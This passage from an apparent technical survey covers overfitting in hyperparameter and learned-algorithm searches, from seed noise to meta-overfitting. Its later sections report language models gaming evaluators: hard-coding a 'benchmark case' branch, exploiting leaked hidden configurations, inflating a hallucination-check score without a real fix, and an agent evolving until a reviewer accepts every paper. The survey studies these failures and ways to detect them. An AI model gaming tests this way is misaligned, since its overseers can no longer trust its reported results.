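Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025) reanalysed seven large collections of hyperparameter searches in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*. Among searches that had at some point found at least a small real improvement over the default setting, about 60% ended with a choice that did as well on test data as every setting that had led earlier in the search. About 10% ended with a choice that did worse than the default. These searches tried settings at random or from a fixed grid, so earlier scores did not shape later candidates. The losses therefore came from choosing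 a setting that had scored well by luck, without the extra risk that comes from using earlier scores to choose later candidates.

### Reusable holdouts

One remedy is to return less information about the held-out items. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, designed a procedure called Thresholdout, which stands between the search and a hidden holdout set:

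1. Compute the candidate's score on the training set and on the holdout set.
2. If the two differ by less than a slightly randomised threshold, return the training score.
3. Otherwise, return the holdout score with some random noise added, and deduct one from a fixed budget.
4. Stop answering when the budget runs out.

In most rounds, the search receives only confirmation that its training score was about right. The number of questions the procedure can safely answer grows exponentially with the size of the holdout set, as long as the training score is rarely misleading.

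Dwork and colleagues demonstrated the danger with a training set and a holdout set of 10,000 examples each. Every example had 10,000 random attributes and a label chosen by a coin flip. They selected 500 attributes that seemed to predict the label in both sets and combined them into a classifier. Its accuracy on the holdout was over 63%, although no classifier can do better than 50% on new examples. Thresholdout prevented this overfitting, but the accuracy it reported could differ from the holdout accuracy by up to 4 points.

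Blum and Hardt's Ladder applies a similar idea to leaderboards. It publishes a new score only if that score beats the previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old one. With a margin of one point, it can publish at most about 100 improvements, however many candidates the search submits. With k candidates, its worst-case error grows only with the cube root of log k, whereas an ordinary leaderboard's error can grow with √k.

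These guarantees require a lot of data. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the Ladder needs about a million test items to guarantee an error of one point. Collecting that many is infeasible when each item is a programming task or a complete training run. For most outer loops, the practical alternative is to keep a held-out set, use it once after the search ends, and replace it before the next search.

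### Random seeds in reinforcement learning

When the candidate is a learning rule, much of the noise in its score comes from training. Two runs of the same rule can end very differently if they use different random seeds. A seed is the number that fixes a run's random choices, such as the agent's starting parameters and its exploration.

*RLDISCOVER* (Li, Ge and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to evolve parts of standard reinforcement-learning algorithms. On a task where a simulated robot arm must pick up and place an object, one evolved program earned returns of 2.9, 2,887.3 and 3.9 with three seeds. Its average is 141 times that of the original algorithm, but the entire gain comes from one run. The search picked its final program from five finalists by their averages over three seeds, and the paper reports those same averages, so the winner's curse applies to them too.

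*What Broke & Why* (2026) calculates how many seeds a fair comparison of two training methods needs. For an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, each method needs about 16 runs if the difference is 5 points, 44 if it is 3 points, and 99 if it is 2 points. These numbers correspond to a standard deviation of about 5 points between seeds.

Suppose an outer loop tests 16 learning rules with three seeds each, and the true spread between rules is 2 points. With this much noise between seeds, the noise in each average is 5/√3, or 2.9 points. By the formula from Hu and Tang, the winner would then look 6.2 points better than the average rule but truly be 2.0 points better.

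Three seeds can also make a result look more certain than it is. *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, compares results from three and 20 seeds on eight tasks. With three seeds, the ranking of the methods remained unclear for most of training. On two tasks, the estimated uncertainty was smaller with three seeds than with 20, because the first three runs happened to agree.

More training runs are not always the best way to reduce noise. In *Memory or a Clock?*, Reveron-Fonseca (2026) trained agents to find a red ball in a small grid world, with 30 seeds for each of two network designs, and then tested every saved agent three more times. The repeated tests separated real differences between seeds from luck during testing. About ten seeds for each design were enough to detect a 10-point gap in final success rate.

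Some researchers instead record only whether an agent "acquired" the task, meaning that it passed a fixed score twice in a row. In Reveron-Fonseca's runs, 76% of the variation in this result came from luck during testing, and detecting the same 10-point gap would have taken about a hundred seeds. An outer loop that scores candidates this way could remove much of its noise by testing each saved agent again, which takes far less computing than training a new one.

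Averaging several good candidates is less sensitive to one lucky run than taking the single best. *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (2026) summarises each method on each task by the top quarter of its hyperparameter settings. If scores are normally distributed, the average of the top quarter is about 1.3 standard deviations above the mean, regardless of the number of settings. The best single score is about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean with 100 settings, and it keeps rising as more are tried.

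### Tuning on the test seeds and the test games

Hyperparameters can overfit to the random seeds used for tuning. *Hyperparameters in Reinforcement Learning and How To Tune Them* (2023) tests several automatic tuning methods. On Acrobot, where an agent has to swing up a two-part arm, the best settings from one method did more than four times worse with new seeds than with the tuning seeds. Tuning on more seeds helped at first, but with more than three, the chosen settings generally did worse on new seeds, which the paper attributes to a harder search problem. It recommends tuning on several seeds and reporting results on others. Readers can rarely check whether this was done because few papers list their tuning seeds.

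The choice of tasks adds more variation. *The Cross-environment Hyperparameter Setting Benchmark for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes 10,000 simulated experiments in which researchers tune on two of six environments and then compare algorithms on all six. The conclusions varied between experiments even with 100 tuning seeds per setting, and varied more with three. Tuning on three environments instead of two made the conclusions noticeably more stable.

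The designers of the Atari benchmark tuned their algorithms on five games and evaluated them on the others. Castro (2025), in *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research*, reports that this practice has become less common and that many papers now tune and evaluate on the same games. Many also use only some of the games to save compute, and different papers choose different ones. Castro compared DQN with Rainbow, a later algorithm that adds several improvements to DQN, on various subsets of the games with five seeds each. Their ranking changed dramatically with the subset.

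## Whether a learned rule works in environments it was not tuned on

Rankings that change with the choice of games point to a problem that extra seeds cannot solve. Training enough agents in each environment to measure every rule's score exactly would stop an outer loop from selecting a rule because of luck. But the selected rule's score could still depend on features that other environments lack, which is called meta-overfitting. For example, in a calculation with no randomness, the step size that solved one parabola in a single step diverged on a steeper one.

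The drop in a selected rule's score outside the search therefore has two parts:

measured score − score elsewhere = (measured score − exact score in training environments) + (exact score in training environments − score elsewhere)

Running more seeds shrinks the first bracket, which is selection noise, but not the second, which is the drop in performance from the training environments to new ones. That drop can also be large simply because the new environments are harder for every rule, so researchers usually run a hand-designed rule in both sets of environments for comparison. If the learned rule beats the hand-designed rule in the training environments but loses to it in the new ones, difficulty alone cannot explain the drop.

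A learned rule may be used with environments, agent network sizes, training lengths or hyperparameters that it was not tuned on. Each kind of change has caused problems for at least one rule: a new environment for MetaGenRL, small networks for Disco103, long training runs for Evolved Policy Gradients, and other values of β for DiscoPOP.

### One task or twenty

Chalmers (1990), in *The Evolution of Learning*, measured how the number of training tasks affects a learned rule. Each genome was a string of 35 bits that encoded a formula for changing the connections of a one-layer neural network. The change in a connection of strength w could depend on w, the input activity a, the network's output o and the correct output t:

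Δw = k₀(k₁w + k₂a + k₃o + k₄t + k₅wa + k₆wo + k₇wt + k₈ao + k₉at + k₁₀ot)

Five bits set the scale k₀, and three bits set each of the other coefficients to 0, ±1, ±2 or ±4.

Each task was to sort patterns of two to seven inputs into two classes. Chalmers scored a formula on a task by starting a network with random connections, training it for ten passes through the examples and measuring how close its outputs came to the correct ones. Chance performance was 50%. The outer loop ran a population of 40 genomes for 1,000 generations and averaged each genome's score over 20 tasks. It tested at most 40,000 of about 34 billion possible genomes.

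One run ended with

Δw = 4a(t − o)

which scored 98.0%. This is the delta rule, a standard method that changes each connection in proportion to the error and to the activity of its input. Another of the ten runs found the same rule with steps a quarter as large, which scored only 89.6%, and two more found close variants. Chalmers had deliberately chosen a family of formulas that contained the delta rule, so the result shows that evolution could find a good rule among many bad ones, not that it could invent one from nothing.

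The final rules from Chalmers's ten runs averaged 92.3% on the 20 tasks used in evolution and 91.9% on ten other tasks. When he used only one task, the rules averaged 89.7% on that task and 53% on the others. The gap narrowed as he added tasks and had almost closed at about ten.

A formula can suit just one task. For example, one task required the network to recognise a single pattern among twelve. The formula Δw = −a ignores the correct answers and soon pushes the output to zero for every pattern. That output is correct for eleven of the twelve patterns, or about 92%, but it would score 50% on a task with equally many examples of each class.

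A one-layer network can learn all 30 of Chalmers's tasks, and the test tasks came from the same pool as the tasks used to tune the rule. Ten tasks were enough to cover this narrow family. A rule that has to train agents on both mazes and video games must work on a much wider range of tasks.

### Training environments chosen by regret

Learned Policy Gradient (LPG) was tested on this larger jump, from grid worlds to Atari. In *Discovering General Reinforcement Learning Algorithms with Adversarial Environment Design*, Jackson, Jiang and colleagues (2023) studied how the choice of grid worlds affects this transfer. They meta-trained LPG on random sets of levels and tested each resulting rule on MinAtar, a set of simplified Atari games. Rules trained on larger sets did better, but five levels hand-designed to include randomness and delayed rewards produced a better rule than 64 random ones.

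To find such levels automatically, Jackson and colleagues looked for levels with high regret, which is how much better the best possible rule would do than the current one:

regret = V(best rule for this level) − V(current rule)

Here V is the agent's return after training. Nobody knows the best rule for each level, so the regret estimate replaces that rule's return with the return of a second agent, trained on the same level with A2C, a hand-designed algorithm. If the A2C agent ends with a return of 0.9 and the agent trained with the learned rule ends with 0.4, the estimated regret is 0.5. A search for levels with low returns would favour impossible ones, but both agents fail on those, so the estimated regret is zero.

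GROOVE keeps a store of levels with high regret. Each new agent trains on either a stored level or a new random one, and its final return updates the store. The learning rule has the same form as LPG.

On unseen grid worlds, LPG earned less than 75% of A2C's return about three times as often as GROOVE did. The two did equally well on the easier half of the levels, so GROOVE's advantage came from the harder ones. After meta-training only on grid worlds, GROOVE had the higher average score on 39 Atari games, LPG had the higher score on 17, and they tied on one. Both still did worse than the best hand-designed algorithms.

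Jackson and colleagues also tried measuring regret against the best policy, which can be calculated exactly in grid worlds. Using this measure gave worse results on all four MinAtar games than using the comparison with A2C. They suspect that the exact measure favours levels that no algorithm could learn in the time available, whereas A2C had the same training time as the learned rule. But relying on A2C also limits the method. If A2C and the learned rule both fail to learn a level, its estimated regret is zero even if a better rule could learn it, so GROOVE gives little priority to levels where A2C is weak.

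### Five ways to find a rule

Goldie and colleagues kept the training environments fixed and varied the method of finding the rule. They compared:

- black-box learning, which trains a neural network by evolution strategies, or by meta-gradients in the case of LPG;
- same-size distillation, which trains a second network of the same size to reproduce the first one's outputs on artificial inputs;
- smaller distillation, which does the same with layers half as wide;
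- symbolic distillation, which evolves a formula that reproduces the network's outputs;
- language-model proposals, in which OpenAI's o3-mini repeatedly rewrites a hand-designed algorithm after seeing how earlier versions scored.

Distillation could help because an imperfect copy may lose some of the original's quirks.

Goldie and colleagues applied these methods to LPG, to the drift function of Learned Policy Optimisation (LPO), and to two learned optimisers, which turn gradients into updates to an agent's parameters. The simpler optimiser, "No Features", uses only the parameter, its gradient and running averages of past gradients. The other, OPEN, also receives information such as how far training has progressed, how deep in the network the parameter lies, and whether the neuron it feeds has become inactive. The researchers tested OPEN with and without a memory.

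The outer loop used either one simulated robot, the four-legged Ant, or four MinAtar games. The tests covered ten environments, including other robots, CartPole and a survival game. The exception was LPG, which was trained on grid worlds and tested only on MinAtar. The table shows which methods did best.

| Learned algorithm | Training environments | New environments |
|---|---|---|
| LPO | Original network and its copies | Language model |
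| No Features | Language model | Language model |
| OPEN without memory | Original network or same-size copy | Original network or same-size copy |
| OPEN with memory | Original network | Language model |
| LPG | – | Distilled copies |

OPEN with memory is the clearest case of meta-overfitting. The original network did well on the MinAtar games it was tuned on, but the language model's optimiser did better in other environments. The language model had started from Adam, the standard hand-designed optimiser, and ended with something very similar. Its optimiser's good results are therefore stronger evidence for Adam than for the search.

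The rules for LPO also stayed close to their starting point, PPO. In the one proposed for Ant, an action with a positive advantage A incurs a penalty of

A(log r − 0.2)²

once log r is greater than 0.2, where r is the action's new probability divided by the old one. This happens at r = 1.22, almost where PPO's penalty begins. PPO then removes the whole incentive to raise r further, whereas the new penalty never removes more than about 60% of it. The rule is thus a more permissive PPO, so it is not surprising that it works in many environments.

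For the two optimisers, the comparison gives the language model an advantage. Its rules used a learning rate that Goldie and colleagues had tuned for the starting algorithm in each test environment, while the neural networks had no such rate. For simple gradient descent, the tuned rates ranged from 0.00025 on CartPole to 1.17 on the game Space Invaders, so no fixed rate could have suited both. The LPO comparison is fairer because every method used an optimiser tuned for each environment.

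The language model failed badly on the version of OPEN without memory. Many of its programs crashed, and it could not combine the roughly 20 inputs into a good rule. Symbolic distillation also failed on this version, and in two cases its formulas produced invalid numbers in new environments. Halving the network's width often made OPEN worse, while a same-size copy did slightly better than the original in new environments after training on MinAtar. Copying the version with memory did not work, probably because the copies learned from sequences of at most 100 steps, while real training can last tens of thousands of steps.

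Goldie and colleagues recommend using a language model when a rule has few, easily understood inputs and there is a good algorithm to start from and time to tune the result in each new environment. They prefer this to symbolic distillation whenever possible. For neural rules without memory, or with short sequences, they suggest trying a same-size copy because it needs no extra experience. For rules with many inputs, they found no practical alternative to black-box learning. Each result comes from a single meta-training run, so repeating the study could change the ranking of methods with similar scores.

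### VeLO beyond its training range

The largest attempt to learn a general rule was in supervised learning. *VeLO* (Metz, Harrison and colleagues, 2022) used about 4,000 months of computing on Google's TPUs to meta-train an optimiser intended to need no tuning. The training tasks covered image classifiers, language models and many other networks. On a benchmark of 83 small tasks, the optimiser always trained faster than Adam with a tuned learning rate, and more than four times faster on about half of them.

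VeLO's performance declined outside the range of its training tasks:

- Above about 500 million parameters, it fell behind hand-designed optimisers. With 8 billion parameters, training was unstable.
- Its outer loop included runs of up to 200,000 steps. On a network that predicts the properties of materials, it did very well up to about 150,000 steps, but runs of 200,000 or more ended with worse results than shorter ones.
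- It had always started from random parameters. When Metz and colleagues used it to continue training a model that another optimiser had partly trained, the loss jumped at once.
- It had never trained on reinforcement learning. With PPO, its simulated Ant walked less well than one trained with Adam, and with evolution strategies the robot only learned to stand still.

Users also have to tell VeLO in advance how many steps a run will last. Rezk, Antoniou and colleagues (2023) found in *Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?* that this number works like a hyperparameter. When they gave VeLO the number of steps that fit in the full time limit, it reached the target training loss in time on a molecular graph task but not on an ad-click prediction task. When they gave it 75% of that number, it reached the target in time only on the ad-click task.

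Rezk and colleagues compared VeLO with five hand-designed optimisers at their default settings on four large tasks. VeLO had the lowest training loss on only one. On image classification its training loss was 0.105, compared with 0.047 for Adam. They point out that the 83 tasks in VeLO's own benchmark were more similar to its training tasks, so its large speed-ups there are weak evidence that it generalises.

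### What VeLO's successors changed

Moudgil, Knyazev and Belilovsky (2026), in *Celo2*, stopped trying to learn the step size. Their small neural network proposes a change Δ for each parameter, and the program then divides the changes by their root mean square:

θ ← θ − ηΔ/rms(Δ)

If the network outputs changes of 3 and 4, the program rescales them to 0.85 and 1.13. Outputs of 300 and 400 give the same result. The network therefore affects only the direction of a step, and the user sets its length with η.

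Meta-training took 4.5 hours on a graphics processor and used four image tasks, with 8 × 8 pixel images and runs of at most 2,000 steps. The resulting rule trained a language model with 1.3 billion parameters, about a million times larger than the networks used in meta-training, and beat both VeLO and a tuned AdamW, a common version of Adam. It also worked in an image-classification run of 50,000 steps and matched AdamW on Atari games where VeLO stopped improving early.

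Some of this success comes from hand-designed parts. Celo2 uses AdamW for some parameters and takes orthogonalisation from Muon, a hand-designed optimiser. Orthogonalisation gives all the directions in a matrix of changes roughly equal strength. Moudgil and colleagues compared Muon with a version of Celo2 on a language model with 124 million parameters. The two differed only in what they orthogonalised, which was momentum for Muon and the learned changes for Celo2. Muon's final loss was 3.3564 and Celo2's was 3.3559, so the learned part was no clear improvement on momentum at this size.

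*Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization* (Huang, Thérien and colleagues, 2026) introduces ELO, a method for training learned optimisers to work over long training runs. Most outer loops start every run from random parameters, so they repeatedly cover the early steps and rarely reach the later ones, where learned optimisers tend to fail. ELO saves the network from the point where a run reached its lowest loss, and starts about 80% of new runs from a saved network.

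ELO also begins by imitating a hand-designed optimiser, which makes all the updates at first and gradually gives way to the learned rule. For a basic learned optimiser with no orthogonalisation, this training raised accuracy on a large image-classification task from 32.1% to 75.2%, compared with 74.0% for AdamW. For Celo2, it raised accuracy from 75.9% to 76.4%.

Celo2 trained with ELO had a lower loss than Muon on language models with 30 million and 124 million parameters, but Muon was better at 1.3 billion. Huang and colleagues had used the 30-million model to decide which optimiser to imitate, and the 124-million model to decide how often to continue from saved networks. Both wins over Muon were therefore on models used to tune the method, which makes the 1.3-billion model the stricter test. They acknowledge that their optimisers transfer less well between model sizes than strong hand-designed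 ones.

### More varied training tasks

Adding training environments improved learned rules in Chalmers's experiment, in LPG's grid worlds and in DiscoRL. But variety helps only with the differences it covers. VeLO was trained on far more varied tasks than Celo2, including language models, yet performed worse than Celo2 on a large language model. VeLO's tasks differed greatly in data and architecture, but very few used networks with even 5% of the 500 million parameters at which its problems began. Including much larger networks would have been impractical because the outer loop has to train each network many times.

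The design of the rule matters as well. *Celo* (2025), the predecessor of Celo2, retrained VeLO's architecture on the same small set of tasks that it used to train its own optimiser. VeLO's architecture did clearly worse than Celo's on 17 evaluation tasks. Because both optimisers were trained on the same tasks, task variety cannot explain the gap, although more variety might have narrowed it.

Task augmentation can imitate some of the effects of large networks without training them. It multiplies a network's parameters by a random constant c before using them. If c is 1,000, the gradients become 1,000 times larger, while the parameter changes needed for the same effect become 1,000 times smaller. A rule that only works with gradients of a certain size will fail on some of these versions. On a language model with 30 million parameters, Celo2's simpler version reached a loss of 3.81 with augmentation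 and 4.42 without it.

Harder practice can also harm the outer loop. When Huang and colleagues often continued training from saved networks without the imitation, meta-training became unstable and the resulting optimiser did badly on language models. An untrained rule makes large errors late in a run, which give the outer loop a very noisy signal for improving the rule.

### Simpler rules

A simple rule is less able to fit the quirks of its training environments. After Li and colleagues simplified the counterfactual-regret algorithm by hand, it did worse on its four training games but better on new ones. Simplification also improved Celo2's design. Earlier learned optimisers of its type produced both a direction and a magnitude for each parameter, and removing the magnitude lowered the loss on the 30-million-parameter language model from 3.90 to 3.81.

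A simple rule is not necessarily general. Δw = −a has a single term and works only on tasks where nearly every answer is the same. A rule can also be too simple to perform well. Celo2's network had a loss of 4.13 with four units per layer, 3.81 with eight and 3.87 with 32. These losses all come from one language model, which Moudgil and colleagues used to choose the design, so the best size could be different for another kind of task. Turning a network into a formula did not reliably improve transfer either. In Goldie and colleagues' tests, the formulas for LPO transferred about as well as the copied networks, but those for the optimisers with more inputs mostly failed.

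Many simple rules transfer well because they leave the learning rate, the setting that depends most on the environment, to the user. The language model's optimisers needed a tuned learning rate in each environment, and Moudgil and colleagues normally tried seven for each task. VeLO had the harder problem of setting the learning rate itself. Seven trial runs are acceptable for a small network but not for a language model that takes weeks to train, so developers have to choose the learning rate on smaller models and hope that it carries over. Huang and colleagues suggest combining ELO with μP, a hand-derived way of scaling a network's initial parameters and learning rates so that settings found on a small model also suit a larger one.

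## Search that exploits its evaluator, and evaluators that change

A learning rule that fails in new environments may still have done what its designers wanted in the old ones. VeLO, for example, did train small networks quickly. But a candidate can also raise its score in ways the designers did not mean to reward. This is called exploiting the evaluator, reward hacking or specification gaming. The evaluator is the benchmark, simulator or judge that scores a candidate's behaviour.

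### Luck, narrow fit and exploitation

Suppose an outer loop searches for fast sorting programs by timing each candidate on the same three lists. One program gets a good time because the computer happened to be idle. Another uses a method that suits nearly sorted lists, and all three lists are nearly sorted. A third recognises the lists and prints stored answers.

Repeating the test exposes the lucky program. The program for nearly sorted lists passes again and does sort, but it is slow on lists in random order. The program with stored answers also passes again, although it cannot sort. New lists would expose it, but not a program that tampers with the clock, because that trick works on every list. Held-out tasks therefore catch exploitation only if the trick fails on them.

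### GPU programs that recognise the test

Gallego measured how often a search produces such programs when nobody asks for them. Three language models (Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5) tried to speed up programs for the graphics processor of an Apple computer. There were 22 tasks from scientific computing and cryptography. Each search ran for 10 to 15 rounds:

1. The model receives the task, the best program so far and the latest test results, and writes a new version.
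2. The new version runs on three configurations, such as three problem sizes.
3. Its score is an average of how close it comes to the hardware's maximum speed, or zero if any answer is wrong.
4. The new version replaces the old one only if its score is higher.

After the last round, Gallego ran the surviving program once on a fourth configuration whose results the search had never received. The instructions required programs to work for any configuration.

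Of 65 searches, 53 produced a program at least 5% faster than the original on the measured configurations. In 16 of these 53 wins (30%), the program was less than 5% faster on the hidden configuration, or gave wrong answers there. Luck explains little of this, because repeated timings of the same program usually gave scores within 1% of each other. An audit assigned a cause to each failure:

| Cause | Wins | Example: speed-up when measured | Speed-up when hidden |
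|---|---|---|---|
| Code tuned to the measured configurations | 9 | 8.14× | 0.90× |
| Wrong results in cases the search never ran | 2 | 36.5× | wrong answers |
| Strategy fitted to the test data | 3 | 6.87× | 1.02× |
| Harmless: no room for improvement | 2 | 1.26× | 1.00× |

The 8.14× example comes from a cryptographic task in which the program multiplies the entries of d tables. All the measured configurations had d = 2, and the hidden one had d = 3 and a different kind of arithmetic. Opus 4.7 added a branch that ran a short, optimised calculation if d was 2 and a general method otherwise. In its explanation, it called d = 2 "the benchmark case". On the hidden configuration, the program was 10% slower than the one the search started from.

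In the 36.5× example, Gemini wrote code for a second kind of arithmetic that only the hidden configuration used, and got one constant slightly wrong. No measured configuration ran that code, so the error did not lower the score. GPT-5.5 got the constant right on the same task, and its program was 46 times faster on the measured configurations and 27 times faster on the hidden one.

Some strategies fit the test data too narrowly. For example, the program with a 6.87× speed-up sorted points into buckets and relied on the points being spread evenly. In the hidden data, about 38% of the points fell into one bucket, and the speed-up almost vanished.

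Some of the nine cases of tuned code are also hard to classify. In one, Opus rewrote a multiplication routine to use a small table. In the measured configurations, which called the routine three times per thread, the program ran 2.1 times faster. The hidden configuration called it 15 times, which used up the processor's fastest memory, and the program ran at a third of its original speed. The code had no branch for detecting the test, and the model's recorded reasoning contained no mention of the hidden case. By the distinction above, this looks more like narrow fit than exploitation.

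A language model graded the cases, and Gallego reviewed the results. A second model, without seeing the first one's grades, agreed on 15 of 21 cases. The count of 16 failures is therefore more reliable than the breakdown by cause. Gallego also used only one chip and ran each combination of task and model once. When he repeated three of the searches, the program for the d-table task again became slower on the hidden configuration, this time through a different shortcut. The search that had produced the multiplication routine found no improvement, and the third search again produced a program that transferred.

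### When the hidden test is not hidden

The other 37 wins (70%) carried over to the hidden configuration. One program for calculations on elliptic curves was 2.70 times faster on the measured curve and 2.71 times faster on a different one. But four of the 37 carried over because the instructions had mistakenly revealed the hidden configuration. In one of these, Gemini wrote a fast path for exactly the case the instructions named. Without these four, 33 of the 53 wins (62%) carried over.

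Gallego then reran the three affected tasks with all three models, once with the hidden case revealed and once without. Four of the nine programs had a special branch for the hidden case when the instructions revealed it, and all four branches disappeared when the instructions did not. On the hidden case, one GPT-5.5 program went from 2.31 times faster when it was revealed to 32% slower when it was not. The pass rate barely changed, from seven of nine with the case revealed to eight of nine without, but passing with the case revealed did not show that a program could handle an unfamiliar one.

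Keeping the configuration secret is not enough if a model can guess it. In one of the runs without disclosure, GPT-5.5 still wrote code for the hidden case, a standard size in a published cryptographic scheme. Gallego draws six rules from the audit:

- **Check the instructions for leaks.** Three of the 12 cryptographic tasks had one.
- **Choose a hidden case that nobody can list in advance.** Two problem sizes, 192 and 1,536, caught programs that had special code for powers of two.
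- **Do not rely on prohibitions in the prompt.** The instructions for the d-table task banned fixing configuration values in the code. The program obeyed by reading d while running, then branched on it.
- **Search the code for suspicious branches, but also run it.** No such search would have found the problem with the multiplication routine.
- **Measure performance on the hidden case as well as correctness.** Eight of the nine programs with tuned code gave correct answers there but were slower than the original.
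- **Report why programs fail, as well as how many.** A failure rate of 30% includes harmless cases and leaves out wins that depended on a leak.

The second rule has a mathematical basis. A program with five branches can cover every case if the hidden case is one of five standard values, but a program with 100 branches has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of covering a hidden case drawn from 100,000 equally likely sizes. Gallego proves that score inflation from such branches becomes small when no single value is likely. The proof does not cover programs that treat whole ranges of values differently, or strategies that rely on the statistics of the data. In a simulation with 25,600 equally likely values, branching on ranges inflated the score nearly 50 times as much as branching on single values.

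### What carries over to learning rules

These searches produced GPU programs, not learning rules, so the 30% figure does not estimate how often a learned rule would fail. But learning rules have a similar opportunity to exploit their evaluator. An outer loop scores each rule on a few environments, and a rule written as code may be able to recognise them by the number of actions, the size of the observations or the length of training. LPG makes this harder by hiding observations and the list of actions from the rule. Prohibitions also failed in the search by Sygkounas and colleagues, where CG-FPD used two methods that the prompt had banned.

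Preventing the search from editing its scoring code removes one route to exploitation. In *Autonomous Discovery of Wireless Communications Algorithms*, Aït Aoudia, Hoydis and colleagues (2026) used language models to evolve radio receivers, and let the models run the evaluation tool but not change it. The researchers warn that algorithms can still overfit to the tool's simulated radio channels and to the hardware used for timing. They suggest a second tool that would only identify overfitted algorithms, so that the search does not build on them. Each rejection would still give the search some information about the second tool, so the final test would need separate data.

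### The Darwin Gödel Machine's tool-use check

A system that rewrites itself can also exploit its evaluator. In a preliminary study in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) used their system to search for remedies for hallucination, in this case false output about tool use. The system raised its score on the hallucination check without fixing the problem. Selection depended only on the score, so it could not favour a real remedy over the exploit.

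In a self-modifying system, a trick that inflates an agent's score can also spread, because the agent is more likely to become a parent and its descendants inherit its code. Zhang and colleagues warn that if a benchmark leaves out properties such as safety, repeated self-modification could worsen the resulting problems over generations. They ran all agents in isolated environments with time limits and kept a record of every change. These measures limit the damage and help people trace problems, but they do not correct a misleading evaluation.

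The Darwin Gödel Machine's main results are better supported because the researchers also tested its agents on a benchmark they had not evolved on. The best agent evolved on SWE-bench solved 28.9% of Polyglot tasks, compared with 14.2% for the starting agent and 30.7% for the agent evolved on Polyglot. The agent evolved on Polyglot transferred less well, solving 24.5% of SWE-bench tasks, compared with 20.0% for the starting agent and 50.0% for the agent evolved on SWE-bench. Most of the skill gained on SWE-bench therefore carried over to Polyglot, but much of the possible gain on SWE-bench required evolving on SWE-bench itself.

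### Letting the evaluator evolve

A search that runs against a fixed evaluator has unlimited time to find the evaluator's weaknesses. Tasks such as writing a scientific paper have no automatic test, so the evaluator has to be another language-model agent, which has weaknesses of its own. In one experiment by Iacob and colleagues, a paper-writing agent evolved under a fixed reviewer until the reviewer accepted all 75 of its validation papers. A reviewer that accepts every paper can no longer guide the search.

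Their Red Queen Gödel Machine lets the evaluator evolve along with the agents it judges. It takes its name from the biologist Leigh Van Valen's Red Queen hypothesis, that species have to keep adapting because their competitors do. The search consists of periods called epochs:

1. At the start of an epoch, the system freezes one evaluator, which judges all agents until the epoch ends.
2. Meanwhile, the search produces new versions of both the agents and the evaluator. It scores the evaluators on an anchor, a fixed set of examples with known verdicts.
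3. At the end of the epoch, the evaluator with the best anchor score takes over. The current one stays if there is a tie.
4. After a change of evaluator, the system erases every score that depended on the old one. It keeps the agents themselves and any scores from other sources, such as program tests.

If the system did not erase scores, an agent that a lenient reviewer accepted 38 times out of 40 would rank above a better agent that a strict reviewer accepted 25 times out of 40. When Iacob and colleagues turned erasure off, outdated scores accumulated and the system stopped replacing its reviewer. To save computing, the system rescores an old agent only when the search returns to it. Each checkpoint comes after about twice as many evaluations as the one before, so even redoing every affected score at every checkpoint would take at most twice as many evaluations as the search itself.

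The anchor labels for papers are human decisions to accept or reject them, and those for proofs are human grades for answers to Olympiad problems. For the DeepSWE programming benchmark, the labels come from running tests on code that language models wrote.

### What the replacement guarantee covers

Let Q be an evaluator's true accuracy on the anchor, and suppose every measured score is within η of Q. If a new evaluator replaces the old one because its measured score is higher, then

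Q(new) ≥ measured(new) − η ≥ measured(old) − η ≥ Q(old) − 2η

A replacement therefore loses at most 2η. If η is 0.03, an evaluator with a true accuracy of 0.80 might have a measured accuracy of 0.77. A challenger measured at 0.78 could have a true accuracy of 0.75, so replacing the old evaluator would lose 0.05, within the limit of 0.06. The same limit applies relative to every evaluator in the comparison, so losses cannot add up over several replacements as long as earlier evaluators remain in it.

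The measured score is deliberately cautious: it is the 5th percentile of the plausible accuracies given an evaluator's record. An evaluator that judges 8 of 10 examples correctly scores 0.53, while one that judges 75 of 100 correctly scores 0.67. This makes it harder for an evaluator to win by being lucky on a few examples.

The caution also makes the formal guarantee weak for small anchors. If the 100 examples are the whole anchor, the second evaluator's true accuracy is 0.75 and its score is 0.67. That makes η at least 0.08, so the guarantee allows a loss of 0.16. The actual loss would usually be smaller, because evaluators with similar records have similar amounts deducted from their scores. More importantly, Q measures accuracy on the anchor, which may differ from accuracy on the work the evolving agents produce.

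### Results on programming tasks

On DeepSWE, a code reviewer evolved along with the coding agent and judged its changes, while program tests scored the agent directly. The baseline, HGM-H, applied the Huxley-Gödel Machine's search to Hyperagents and used only the tests. Both searches used GPT-6 Astra, at high effort for the meta agent that rewrote the code and at low effort for the agents it was improving.

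The best coding agent from the Red Queen Gödel Machine passed 23 of the 28 held-out tasks (82.1%), and the best from the baseline passed 21 (75.0%). With more reasoning effort, the results were 24 to 22 and 24 to 23. These results come from one search per method, so another pair of searches could reverse the order. On Polyglot, the Red Queen Gödel Machine passed 71.7% of 166 tasks and the baseline 69.9%, a difference of three tasks, but the Red Queen Gödel Machine reached its score with fewer tokens.

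The reviewer's verdicts probably did not cause the gain on DeepSWE. The system replaced its reviewer three times before it produced the winning coding agent. The replacements accepted 93% to 100% of the changes that failed the tests and about the same share of those that passed, so their verdicts carried almost no information about which agents were better.

Evolving a reviewer may also have helped because work on the reviewer could improve the coding agent too. Of the accepted code edits, 83% changed code shared by the two agents or both agents' own code. A larger token budget is a less likely explanation. The new system found its best agent after 587 million tokens and the baseline found its best after 429 million, but the baseline then ran to about 2.5 billion tokens without improving on it.

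A later reviewer was more selective. On 337 changes that it and an earlier reviewer had both judged, it accepted 19% of those that failed the tests, compared with 85% for its predecessors. But it also rejected more of the changes that passed, accepting 47% of them, compared with 89%.

### The adversarial pool

Reviewers evolved on human-written papers can accept too many machine-written ones. The HGM-H reviewer accepted 45% of a test set of human-written papers, but between 64% and 86% of the papers from three evolved writing agents. To counter this, Iacob and colleagues added an adversarial pool. When a new reviewer replaces an old one, the machine-written papers that the old one accepted go into the pool. Half of a later reviewer's score comes from accepting good papers in the anchor, a quarter from rejecting bad ones, and a quarter from rejecting papers in the pool.

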